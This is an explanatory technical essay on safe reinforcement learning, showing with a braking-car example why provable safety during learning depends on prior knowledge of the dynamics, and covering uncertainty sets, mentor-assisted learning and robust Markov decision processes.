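# How safe reinforcement learning guarantees depend on known dynamics

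## What a safety guarantee for a learning controller says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Errors are harmless in a video game or a simulator, but on a car or a drone they can wreck the machine or hurt somebody. Researchers in a separate field, safe reinforcement learning, therefore look for ways to keep the program within limits. Their strongest results are theorems that a learning controller will not break its constraints.

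Nearly all of those theorems hold only if the designer knows how the controlled system behaves, exactly or within bounds, and supplies a safe way to start. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) states that safety guarantees in general can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A car that has to brake before an obstacle illustrates most of those assumptions.

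### States, actions and constraints

The car's state at each moment is its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. The controller picks an action, which is how hard to brake. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning means changing the policy. The dynamics are the rule, deterministic or random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. A constraint is a condition that every state must meet. For the car, d must never fall below zero.

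*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) works through almost the same case with a time step of 0.1 seconds. At each step the distance shrinks by 0.1 × v and the speed drops by 0.1 times the deceleration, which cannot exceed 10 m/s². The example shows that meeting the constraint now does not ensure meeting it later. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 5 metres from the obstacle, has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent a collision because the car needs 20 metres to stop even at maximum braking.

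A guarantee therefore needs a second, smaller set of states, called a safe set, from which some known controller can avoid all future constraint violations. If the car can decelerate at b, the states with d ≥ v²/(2b) form a safe set, because full braking from any of them stops the car in time. This set depends on the car's dynamics through b.

Papers define "safe set" differently. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) calls the acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserves "safe set" for the largest part of it in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses "safe set" for the states that satisfy the constraints at this instant and "feasible set" for the persistently safe ones. A theorem about staying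 in the safe set is much weaker under the second definition, because that set still includes the doomed car at 5 metres.

### A correct proof and a crash

Suppose the car approaches at v = 20 m/s and the designer assumes that its brakes can slow it at b = 8 m/s². Under constant deceleration the car stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b), which is 400/16 = 25 metres. The designer gives the learning program full control until the obstacle is 25 metres away, and then has the car brake fully. The proof of safety is that after x metres of braking the squared speed is v² − 2bx, which reaches zero at x = 25.

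Now suppose the true value of b is 6. After 25 metres the squared speed is 400 − 2 × 6 × 25 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. It needed 33.3 metres to stop. The proof is valid, but it assumed the wrong value of b. The model mismatch, which is the difference between the assumed dynamics and the true ones, was a quarter of the assumed braking power, and it left the car with half its initial speed. The impact speed is v√(1 − b_true/b_assumed), which rises steeply as soon as b_true falls below b_assumed. If the brakes are only one per cent weaker than assumed, the car hits the obstacle at a tenth of its initial speed, 2 m/s.

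Errors this large or larger are common. The British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* says that stopping distances on wet roads are at least double those on dry roads. If the braking distance doubles, b is halved, and the car using the 25-metre rule arrives at 14 m/s.

More formal proofs still depend on the premise. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves in a formal logic that a wheeled robot will not actively collide with an obstacle while it follows the control model, if it starts inside its area and far enough from the obstacle. The required distance includes the term v²/(2B), where the braking power B is taken as given. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the equations of motion in such models are often just an assumption about how the world behaves.

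### Why safety during learning is harder

A finished policy no longer changes, so engineers can run it in a simulator, try to verify it, and discard it if it fails. A policy that is still learning changes from one attempt to the next, and every version drives the real car.

Many methods called safe reinforcement learning do not guarantee safety during training. Some treat safety as a penalty in the reward. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner under such soft constraints can still try any action, so it can be unsafe in training, especially at the start. Others use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the learner maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a budget. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*,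 observe that CMDP methods typically make only the final policy safe. Poor performance is tolerable during training, but a collision does harm even if the final policy is safe.

The deeper difficulty is that the learner can collect data only where it already knows how to stay safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) describe the resulting loop, in which a larger safe region yields a better model and a better model allows a larger safe region. They also rule out halting the experiment just before something goes wrong, since a moving car cannot stop instantly.

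*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) treats the problem as one of timing. The designer has to certify the policy before anyone knows which environment is the real one, so a single policy must meet the risk limit under every model that is plausible at the outset. The policy may still adapt and drive differently on different roads, but the safety requirement covers all of them from the first step. Evidence also has to arrive before the action that depends on it. A car can learn something about b at no loss by braking hard when the obstacle is 100 metres away, but if it first tests its brakes at 25 metres, it learns the same thing too late.

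### The conditional form

Write f for the true dynamics and F for the uncertainty set, the set of dynamics that the guarantee covers. Most theorems in the field then have this shape:

> If f belongs to F, and the system starts in a set of states from which a known controller keeps it safe under every member of F, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learning controller satisfies the constraints at all times.

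The condition that f belongs to F is called coverage. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called a hard guarantee. Some theorems use a safe initial policy instead of the safe starting set. This is a policy already known to satisfy the constraints before learning begins.

Krasowski and colleagues give the hard version of the guarantee, which is that if the system starts in a provably safe state, a sequence of provably safe actions exists that keeps it safe until the end of the episode. Their F is a "conformant" model, meaning it includes everything the real system might do that matters for safety. They state that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where no such model is available.

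Prajapat and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for dynamics that the controller learns while it runs. They assume a known limit on the complexity of f, a limit on how fast f can change as its input changes (a Lipschitz constant), and a known safe starting set within which some controller can keep the system under any dynamics in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then satisfies its constraints at every time step.

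*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes a cautious policy that keeps expected cost within budget for every f in the initial uncertainty set. The algorithm switches to this policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, would reach the budget. Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, the constraint holds with probability 1 − δ in every episode of learning. Newer algorithms differ more in method than in assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces the constraints on a finite sample of possible dynamics, and its high-probability guarantee also depends on regularity conditions.

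Coverage is the obvious place where knowledge of the dynamics enters. It is not the only one.

| Part of the theorem | What the designer has to know | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | The true dynamics lie in it | The true b lies in the assumed range |
| Constants that turn data into an uncertainty set | Size of the noise, limits on how fast and how intricately f can vary | How far a measured deceleration can be from the true one |
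| Safe starting set or safe initial policy | It is safe under every member of F | The 25 metres, which came from b = 8 |
| Check on each proposed action | Where the action could lead under every member of F | Whether the car can still stop after waiting another 0.1 seconds, which uses up 2 metres |
| Passage of time | The same f applies throughout | It does not start to rain |

These entries tend to fail together. The backup controller takes over when the learner's action cannot be shown to be safe. The car's designer used the number 8 both to decide when this must happen and to show that full braking would then suffice, so one wrong number invalidated both the check and the backup. Fisac and colleagues prove that coverage need not hold everywhere. It is enough for their bound to be correct along the boundary of some smaller region inside the safe set, provided the backup controller acts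 there, but the designer must know at which boundary the bound is correct.

### Known exactly, known up to a bound, learned with a bound

"Known dynamics" can mean that the uncertainty set has a single member. The designer asserts that b is 8 and computes everything from that value. Yang and colleagues' braking tutorial does this, as do many textbook proofs. Fisac and colleagues doubt that anyone can safely assume perfect knowledge of a physical robot, but they add that designers always know something about its dynamics.

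It can also mean that the designer knows the dynamics up to a bound. Fisac and colleagues write the system's motion as a known function with one unknown part, a disturbance that depends on the state, and assume that the disturbance at each state lies within a given set. For the car, the assumption might be that b lies between 6 and 9. The controller then has to plan for 6 and start braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle. If b is really 8, the car stops more than 8 metres short because the controller allowed for weaker braking. A bound assumes less than an exact value does, but it can still be false, and if b is really 5 the car hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

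The controller may instead learn the dynamics with a bound, shrinking the uncertainty set as data come in. Saligrama uses a braking example here too, in which a vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall, brakes fully, and records its deceleration. Suppose 25 tests give an average of 7.8 m/s², and each measurement has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The nominal model, the best single description, is then b = 7.8 m/s², which gives a braking distance of 25.6 metres for a car at 20 m/s.

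Saligrama shows that acting on the best estimate is unsafe with probability one half, however many tests come first, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. The controller should therefore subtract a margin from the estimate. For a failure probability of 5 per cent, the margin is 1.645 × 1/√25, or about 0.33, so the controller plans for 7.47 and brakes at 26.8 metres. Roughly one extra metre cuts the procedure's failure rate from one in two to one in twenty. This margin covers a single decision, and a guarantee over a series of runs needs a wider one.

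The learned bound also depends on assumptions. Every test must involve the same b, and the designer must know the size of the measurement error. The first test needs a speed that is safe for the weakest brakes thought possible, so the controller starts with an assumed bound. For more complicated systems, researchers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The limit on the complexity of f then plays a role similar to that of these assumptions.

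### What the probability ranges over

Two safety theorems can give the same probability, 1 − δ, for different events. In the survey by Brunke and colleagues, a probabilistic constraint holds with a stated probability at each time step. Prajapat and colleagues bound the chance that a violation ever occurs. At ten steps a second, a 99 per cent chance of safety per step leaves about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through one minute without a violation, if failures are independent. A CMDP guarantee instead limits expected cost. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, then, leaving aside discounting, one episode in a hundred can end in a collision without breaking the constraint.

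Theorems also differ in where the randomness comes from. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) both stress that, in the frequentist reading, the unknown function is fixed and only the data are random. The car's b is therefore fixed, and the 95 per cent describes how often a fresh set of 25 noisy tests would lead to a sufficient margin. So δ allows for unlucky measurements but not for a wet road after 25 dry tests, and lowering it from 5 per cent to one in a million would not change that.

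In the Bayesian reading, the probability averages over the designer's prior beliefs about which world is real. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) treats the unknown function as a random draw from a Gaussian process whose settings are also drawn from a prior. A designer who is 95 per cent sure that b is at least 7 can brake at 28.6 metres and claim 95 per cent safety in this sense. But if the car has b = 6, it will hit the obstacle on every run. A practical advantage of this approach is that data can narrow down the Gaussian process's settings in a straightforward way, which according to the 2021 paper has no evident frequentist counterpart.

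## Why some prior knowledge of the dynamics is unavoidable

The theorems in the previous section all assume that the designer already knows something about the dynamics. No algorithm can avoid this assumption, because if a learner knows nothing about the dynamics, no first action can be proved safe. The argument has four premises, in which "world" means one possible version of the dynamics.

1. The guarantee must hold in every world that the learner has not yet ruled out.
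2. The learner can rule out a world only by acting and observing the result.
3. For every available first action, some remaining world makes that action fatal.
4. Failure is permanent.

Before its first action, a learner with no prior knowledge has observed nothing, so it cannot rule out any possible dynamics. Whichever action it picks is fatal under some of them, and in that case the safety guarantee is false. The learner may discover its mistake afterward, but it cannot undo the action.

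*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a simple example, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

### Two pedals and two worlds

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres from an obstacle. It has two pedals, A and B. One brakes at 8 m/s² and the other accelerates, but the learning program does not know which is which. The program must choose a pedal every 0.1 seconds. In world A the brake is pedal A, and in world B it is pedal B.

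Full braking stops the car in 225/16 = 14.1 metres, so a program that presses the brake at once stops with 0.9 metres to spare. If it presses the accelerator for a single step, the car covers at least 1.5 metres, which leaves at most 13.5 metres when it needs more than 14 to stop. That step reveals which pedal is the brake, but the car can no longer stop in time. Coasting for one step would also use 1.5 metres and leave too little room to stop.

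Let p be the probability that the program presses pedal A first, which is 0 or 1 for a deterministic program and can be anything in between for a randomised one. The program has received the same information in both worlds, so p is the same in both. It fails on its first step with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A program that tosses a fair coin achieves the lowest possible worst case, failing with probability 1/2 in each world. Any theorem that covers both worlds and bounds the failure probability below 1/2 is therefore false.

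The bound of 1/2 comes from having two actions. If there are ten pedals and only one brakes, then by the same sum every program fails with probability at least 9/10 in some world. If there are a hundred actions and each world makes just one fatal, the bound falls to 1/100. With finitely many actions, the bound stays above zero as long as every action is fatal in some world.

The starting state matters too. From 100 metres away, briefly pressing either pedal would be a harmless test, like the early brake test in the previous section. Yang and colleagues allow the experimenter to start the system in any state, so such a test is possible. But the experimenter has to know that 100 metres is far enough. With brakes as weak as 1 m/s², the car would need 112.5 metres to stop, and the test would be fatal. Systems that drift into failure when left alone are even harder, and separate lower bounds apply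 to controlling them without a stabilising controller.

### When the safe action teaches nothing

Many systems have an action that is safe whatever the dynamics are, such as keeping a car parked. The learner can then avoid failure forever, but it may never learn to do anything useful.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves this for a problem with T rounds. In each round the learner picks an action and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. An action is safe if an unknown constraint function is at most zero at that action. The learner knows only a class of functions that contains the constraint function, and after each action it receives a noisy measurement of the constraint function's value at that action. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best action that is safe in every round.

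Sridharan and Yoo state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions, A₀, that is safe under every function in the class. As measurements arrive, the learner discards functions that do not fit them. It can then add any action that is safe under all the functions that remain. But this growth can stop. Let P be a set of safe actions such that:

- for every action outside P, some function in the class agrees with the true one everywhere on P but makes that action unsafe;
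- the best action in P has a loss at least c higher than the best safe action overall.

Even perfect measurements at every point of P cannot show that any action outside P is safe. A learner that starts with P and must, with high probability, satisfy the constraint in every round can therefore never leave P. It loses at least c per round, so its regret over T rounds is at least cT. This regret is linear, which means the average loss per round never falls below c.

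In the simplest example, the constraint functions are linear and A₀ contains only the action zero. Every such function equals zero at zero, so a measurement there gives the same result whichever function is the true one. Similarly, nobody can assess a car's brakes while it stays parked. If each trip is worth 1 and staying parked is worth 0, missing a thousand trips gives a regret of 1,000.

The result changes if the learner starts with more actions known to be safe. Suppose an action a is safe when f·a ≤ b, where f is an unknown d-dimensional vector, and the learner knows from the start that all actions of length up to b are safe. For linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows as (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the radius of the initial safe set doubles the bound.

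Their problem has no states, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. The lower bound still matters for reinforcement learning, because the problem with states includes theirs as a special case. For example, if a car repeatedly approaches the same obstacle, each approach is a round, the approach speed is the action, and the dynamics determine which speeds are safe.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show that a smoothness assumption is not always enough to prevent linear regret. In each round, their learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one reference input. Suppose all T inputs lie at distance T from the reference. The smoothness limit then allows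 both a good world, where every commitment gives a reward of 1, and a bad world, where every commitment gives 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once loses 999 in the bad world, while always abstaining forgoes 1,000 in the good one. Abstaining gives no information about which world the learner is in, so no algorithm can avoid linear regret in both.

### Averaging, data and simulators

Methods that learn safely, or nearly so, drop at least one of the four premises. For example, the designer can require safety on average over possible worlds instead of in each one, as in the Bayesian reading of 1 − δ, and accept guaranteed failure in a world she thinks unlikely.

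The learner can also use outside information to rule out worlds before it acts. A camera that recognises the brake pedal 99 times in 100 cuts the failure probability in the pedal example from 1/2 to 1/100. This works only because the designer knows how reliable the camera is, which is also prior knowledge.

Offline data have the same limitation, and somebody has to collect them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the dynamics on initial data, then uses that model to train a filter that steers the system away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walker, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the comparison methods, and at most one per run on the cart.

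Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 initial interactions for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, without safety constraints and with every second action replaced by a random one. They began counting failures only afterwards. For a car that acts ten times a second, collecting that much data would take 50 minutes and 111 hours of driving with random inputs. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a real road most of the danger would lie in collecting the data.

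A simulator removes that danger, provided that it matches the real system. It does not remove the need for evidence. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers a learner that can ask for a random next state from any state and action, drawn from the true probabilities. To return an exactly safe policy with probability at least 2/3, the learner needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times

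|S||A| / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

samples. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the factor that discounts each later step, and ρ is the safety margin that the problem leaves available. Halving the margin quadruples the bound, much as it takes about 1/ρ² tosses to detect a bias of size ρ in a coin. And if the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones, the samples describe the wrong system, however many there are.

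### Smoothness and a safe start

Another approach is to assume enough about the worlds that some first action is both safe in all of them and informative. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) contains a short proof that this works. The learner starts with a set of states that the designer knows to be safe, a limit L on how fast the safety value can change between states, and confidence bounds on the measured values. It certifies a new state if the lower bound at some measured state, minus L times the distance between the two states, is still above the safety threshold. If the confidence bounds are correct, each newly certified state is safe, so by induction the learner only ever certifies safe states. The confidence bounds all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability that every step of the exploration is safe is also at least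 1 − δ.

Suppose a car always starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle, and a learner chooses its approach speed. The designer has no formula for the stopping distance and knows only that 10 m/s is safe and that each extra metre per second adds at most 4 metres. The car actually decelerates at 8 m/s², so at 10 m/s it stops in 6.25 metres. With a measurement error of up to 0.75 metres, the learner can be sure that the car needed no more than 7 metres. The remaining 23 metres allow another 23/4 = 5.75 m/s, so the learner can safely try 15.75 m/s. At that speed the car stops in 15.5 metres, and the same calculation allows about 19.2 m/s. By repeating this, the learner approaches the true limit of 21.9 m/s without a collision.

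If the designer had assumed 1 metre instead of 4, they would have certified 33 m/s after the first test, but the car needs 68 metres to stop at that speed.

Liaw and Plaut's positive result has a similar basis. Their algorithm commits only near the reference input, where smoothness limits the possible harm. When the inputs come from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero, although the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The algorithm needs a safe way to abstain and one input where committing is known to help, but it doesn't need a mentor or a full list of safe inputs.

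### Permitting failure

Most learning theory assumes that failure is not permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that proofs typically assume that somebody resets the learner after each episode, or that it can reach any state from any other. If a mechanic rebuilds the car after each crash, the two-pedal problem is trivial, because the program crashes at most once, which is a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent over a thousand approaches.

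A theorem's definition of success can implicitly contain the same assumption. Some theorems compare the learner only with what the best policy could still achieve from the learner's current state. Plaut and colleagues observe that a learner that enters Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad.

Sridharan and Yoo measure how much a learner gains from being allowed to violate the safety constraint. If the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, the learner can choose from all actions that might still be safe. This removes the problem of a safe set that stops growing, but some of those actions are unsafe.

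Some methods explore by using the failures that an expected-cost budget allows. Liaw and Plaut describe methods that rely on a safe fallback policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known amount. With the earlier budget of 0.01 collisions per run and a fallback that averages 0.005, the learner can explore without restriction in about one run in 200, because the expected cost stays within budget even if every one of those runs ends in a crash.

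### Asking a mentor

A learner can also find out what is safe by asking someone who knows. In the pedal example, one question would be enough, but the answer would have to arrive within 0.06 seconds, the time the car takes to travel its spare 0.9 metres.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes when a learner can avoid catastrophe over T steps by asking a mentor for help. At each step the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the learner never observes. The product of these chances across all steps is the learner's overall chance of survival, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the learner asks on a smaller and smaller fraction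 of steps.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, if the number of questions a learner asks its mentor grows more slowly than the time horizon T, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in the worst case the mentor always survives, while the learner almost certainly does not. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each a small two-world problem in which one of two actions is right. An answer in one section doesn't help the learner choose in the others.

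For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and a smoothness constant of 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

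The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods can learn, and that copying the mentor's answer from a similar input reduces the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the second assumption "local generalization". Their algorithm follows an ordinary learning method but asks for help when the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help limits how much each mistake can reduce the chance of survival.

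For inputs with n dimensions, the regret after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs has a regret of 0.01 after a million steps and asks questions on 10 per cent of them. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent still asks on 72 per cent of steps.

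Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to problems with states, where one action can permanently close off others. Their learner earns nearly as much reward as the mentor without being reset, and asks for help less and less often. They acknowledge that the rates are barely better than constant supervision when there are many dimensions. The algorithm also has to measure exactly how far a new situation is from familiar ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

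A learner that relies on a mentor can fairly be described as starting with no prior knowledge of the environment, but the mentor has that knowledge instead, and the learner's safety guarantee is only relative to the mentor. For example, if the mentor overestimates how well a vehicle brakes and would hit an obstacle as a result, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly will hit it too.

### How much knowledge is enough

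Researchers now often say outright that safety requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues write that without it safety is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy without assuming some structure in the unknown dynamics. Eisele and colleagues call safety without any prior knowledge "an ill-defined problem" and give this as their reason for assuming initial data.

Engineers don't start from total ignorance, since anyone who builds a car knows which pedal is the brake. The argument concerns the worst of the possible dynamics, which engineers can usually rule out, so it doesn't imply that real learners will crash half the time. It shows that engineers must rule out that case before the learner's first action, using something other than the learner's own experience.

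The argument also does not show that the designer needs an exact model. In the pedal example, the designer only needs to know that pedal A slows the car by at least 7.5 m/s², because the car then stops within 15 metres. The designer does not need to know the exact braking power or anything about pedal B. Vignola and colleagues likewise require an estimate of the dynamics, a bound on its error, and at least one policy that keeps expected cost below the budget, with some slack, under all dynamics within that bound. The estimate can come from old data or an imperfect simulator.

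A wider error bound is more likely to contain the true dynamics, but fewer policies are safe under all the dynamics it contains. If the designer can say only that pedal A brakes at 7 m/s² or more, the car may need 16.1 metres to stop, so no policy is guaranteed to be safe from 15 metres away.

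## Worst-case guarantees over a set of possible dynamics

A guarantee over an uncertainty set must hold for the worst dynamics in the set. Researchers picture this as a game in which the controller commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary who has seen the policy then picks the dynamics under which it performs worst.

### What goes into the set

The simplest sets bound a physical quantity. A parameter range bounds an unknown constant, such as a braking power b between 6 and 8 m/s². A bounded disturbance is added to the predicted next state and can change at every step, so the brakes might deliver 6 m/s² at one step and 8 at the next. For a car that brakes fully from 20 m/s, both sets give the same braking point, 33.3 metres, because weaker braking is worse at every distance and speed.

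When the dynamics are random, the set contains probability distributions over the next state, and the decision problem is called a robust Markov decision process. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) sorts these sets into parametric sets, sets that constrain moments such as the mean, and sets that limit the discrepancy from a nominal distribution. A designer can also give each transition probability its own interval, such as 0.01 to 0.03 for the chance of skidding. The probabilities must still add up to one, so raising one means lowering another.

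A discrepancy-based set is a ball, meaning all distributions P within some radius of the nominal distribution P₀. Three measures of distance are common:

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to any event.
- KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/P₀(x)) over all outcomes x.
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P₀ into P.

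The choice matters greatly for a distributionally robust constraint, which limits the probability of failure (or the expected cost) under every distribution in the set. Suppose that b is 6, 7 or 8 with equal probability at each stop under the nominal model. The table gives the worst-case probability that a car at 20 m/s hits the obstacle for three braking points.

| Ball around the nominal model | Brakes at 33.3 m, needs b ≥ 6 | Brakes at 40 m, needs b ≥ 5 | Brakes at 50 m, needs b ≥ 4 |
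|---|---|---|---|
| KL, any radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 m/s² | 43% | 10% | 5% |

The KL row is zero because the divergence is infinite whenever P allows an outcome that has zero probability under P₀. A ball of radius 1.1 contains every distribution over 6, 7 and 8, so enlarging it adds no more distributions. The χ² divergence, another popular choice, has the same restriction.

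Total variation does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. A radius of 0.05 lets the adversary give 5 per cent probability to any outcome, including complete brake failure, so braking earlier doesn't help. Braking earlier does help with a Wasserstein ball. If the car brakes at 33.3 metres, the adversary can move the third of the probability at b = 6 to just below 6 using almost none of its allowance of 0.1, then use the rest to move another 10 per cent down from 7. If the car brakes at 50 metres, probability has to move at least 2 m/s² to cause a crash, and the same allowance is enough to move only 5 per cent.

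The designer needs some idea of how the nominal model might be wrong. A Wasserstein ball suits small measurement errors, and a total variation ball suits rare faults of any size. A KL ball makes sense if the list of possible outcomes is complete and only their frequencies are in doubt.

None of the balls in the table covers a wet road on which b is always 4. That road has a total variation distance of 1, a Wasserstein distance of 3 and an infinite KL divergence from the nominal model. The range from 6 to 8 also excludes it. A car that brakes 33.3 metres from the obstacle on that road hits it at 11.5 m/s. Any bound on the damage outside the set needs a further assumption about how far outside it the true dynamics can lie.

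### Computing the worst probability of failure

Let u_k(s) be the lowest probability of failure within k steps that a controller can guarantee from state s, whatever the adversary does. For every k, u_k(s) is 1 if s is a failure state, and u₀(s) is 0 for all other states because no steps remain.

Now add a step. If the controller takes action a and the next state has distribution p, the probability of failure is the sum, over next states s′, of p(s′) times the probability of failing from s′ in the remaining k steps. Suppose that the adversary's choice of p does not restrict what it can do later. It will then make every one of those later probabilities as high as it can, which against the best controller is u_k(s′), and choose the p that puts the most weight on dangerous states. The controller picks the action for which the result is lowest:

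u_{k+1}(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) u_k(s′)

P(s, a) is the set of distributions possible after action a in state s. This is the robust Bellman recursion for failure. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved it for general rewards, and the failure version follows by setting the reward to −1 on first entering a failure state and 0 at every other step. Iyengar also proved that the controller gains nothing by randomising or by remembering earlier states. *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed that the order of play makes no difference, so the controller loses nothing by committing first.

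The maximum inside the recursion usually takes little computation. With intervals, the adversary gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their limits. For KL balls, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion.

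Suppose each step of a ten-step task fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and the system otherwise stays in the same state. The recursion becomes u_{k+1} = 0.03 + 0.97u_k. The worst-case failure probability is 3 per cent after one step, 5.9 per cent after two and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent, after ten. With the nominal value of 0.02, the ten-step probability is 18 per cent. The system therefore meets a 20 per cent limit under the nominal model but exceeds it in the worst case.

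The limit allows a failure rate of at most 2.2 per cent per step. Suppose a second way of doing the task has a nominal rate of 2.1 per cent, known to within 0.1 percentage points. Its total risk is then 19.1 per cent nominally and 19.9 per cent at worst. A designer who needs the guarantee would have to choose this second way, even though the first is better under the nominal models.

Total variation balls can give weak guarantees on long tasks. If the ball has a radius of 0.01 at every step and the adversary can move that much probability directly to failure, every action carries a worst-case failure risk of at least 1 per cent. Over 100 steps, the risk is at least 63 per cent for any controller. The designer can avoid this only by ruling out some of these transitions, which requires more knowledge of the dynamics.

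Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build the set of possible parameters from past observations so that it contains the true ones with probability 1 − β, and then find the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that set. With confidence at least 1 − β, the policy performs at least as well as its computed worst case.

### Rectangularity

The derivation assumed that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its other choices. A set with this property is the product of the separate sets P(s, a). It is called rectangular because its parts can vary independently, like the two coordinates of a point in a rectangle. A weaker version, called s-rectangularity, lets the designer link different actions in one state but not different states. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, describes full rectangularity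 as more conservative but easier to compute with.

For the car with two unlabelled pedals, an s-rectangular set can encode the constraint that exactly one pedal is the brake, so a program that picks a pedal by coin toss fails with probability 1/2. Under full rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately what each pedal does, so it makes both accelerators and the program always fails.

The recursion requires this assumption. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion gives the correct worst case for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor if and only if the set is rectangular once mixtures of its members are included. For other sets, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

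Grand-Clément's proof of this uses a traveller among n towns joined by one-way roads. The traveller earns 1 on each visit to the home town, and the adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. Under this condition, the traveller returns home at least once every n steps on average. Since early rewards count for more, the adversary can reduce the total to its lowest conceivable value only by making every round trip last exactly n steps, which requires a tour that passes through every town once. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. A rectangular set could not include the condition on incoming roads, because that condition links the probabilities at different towns.

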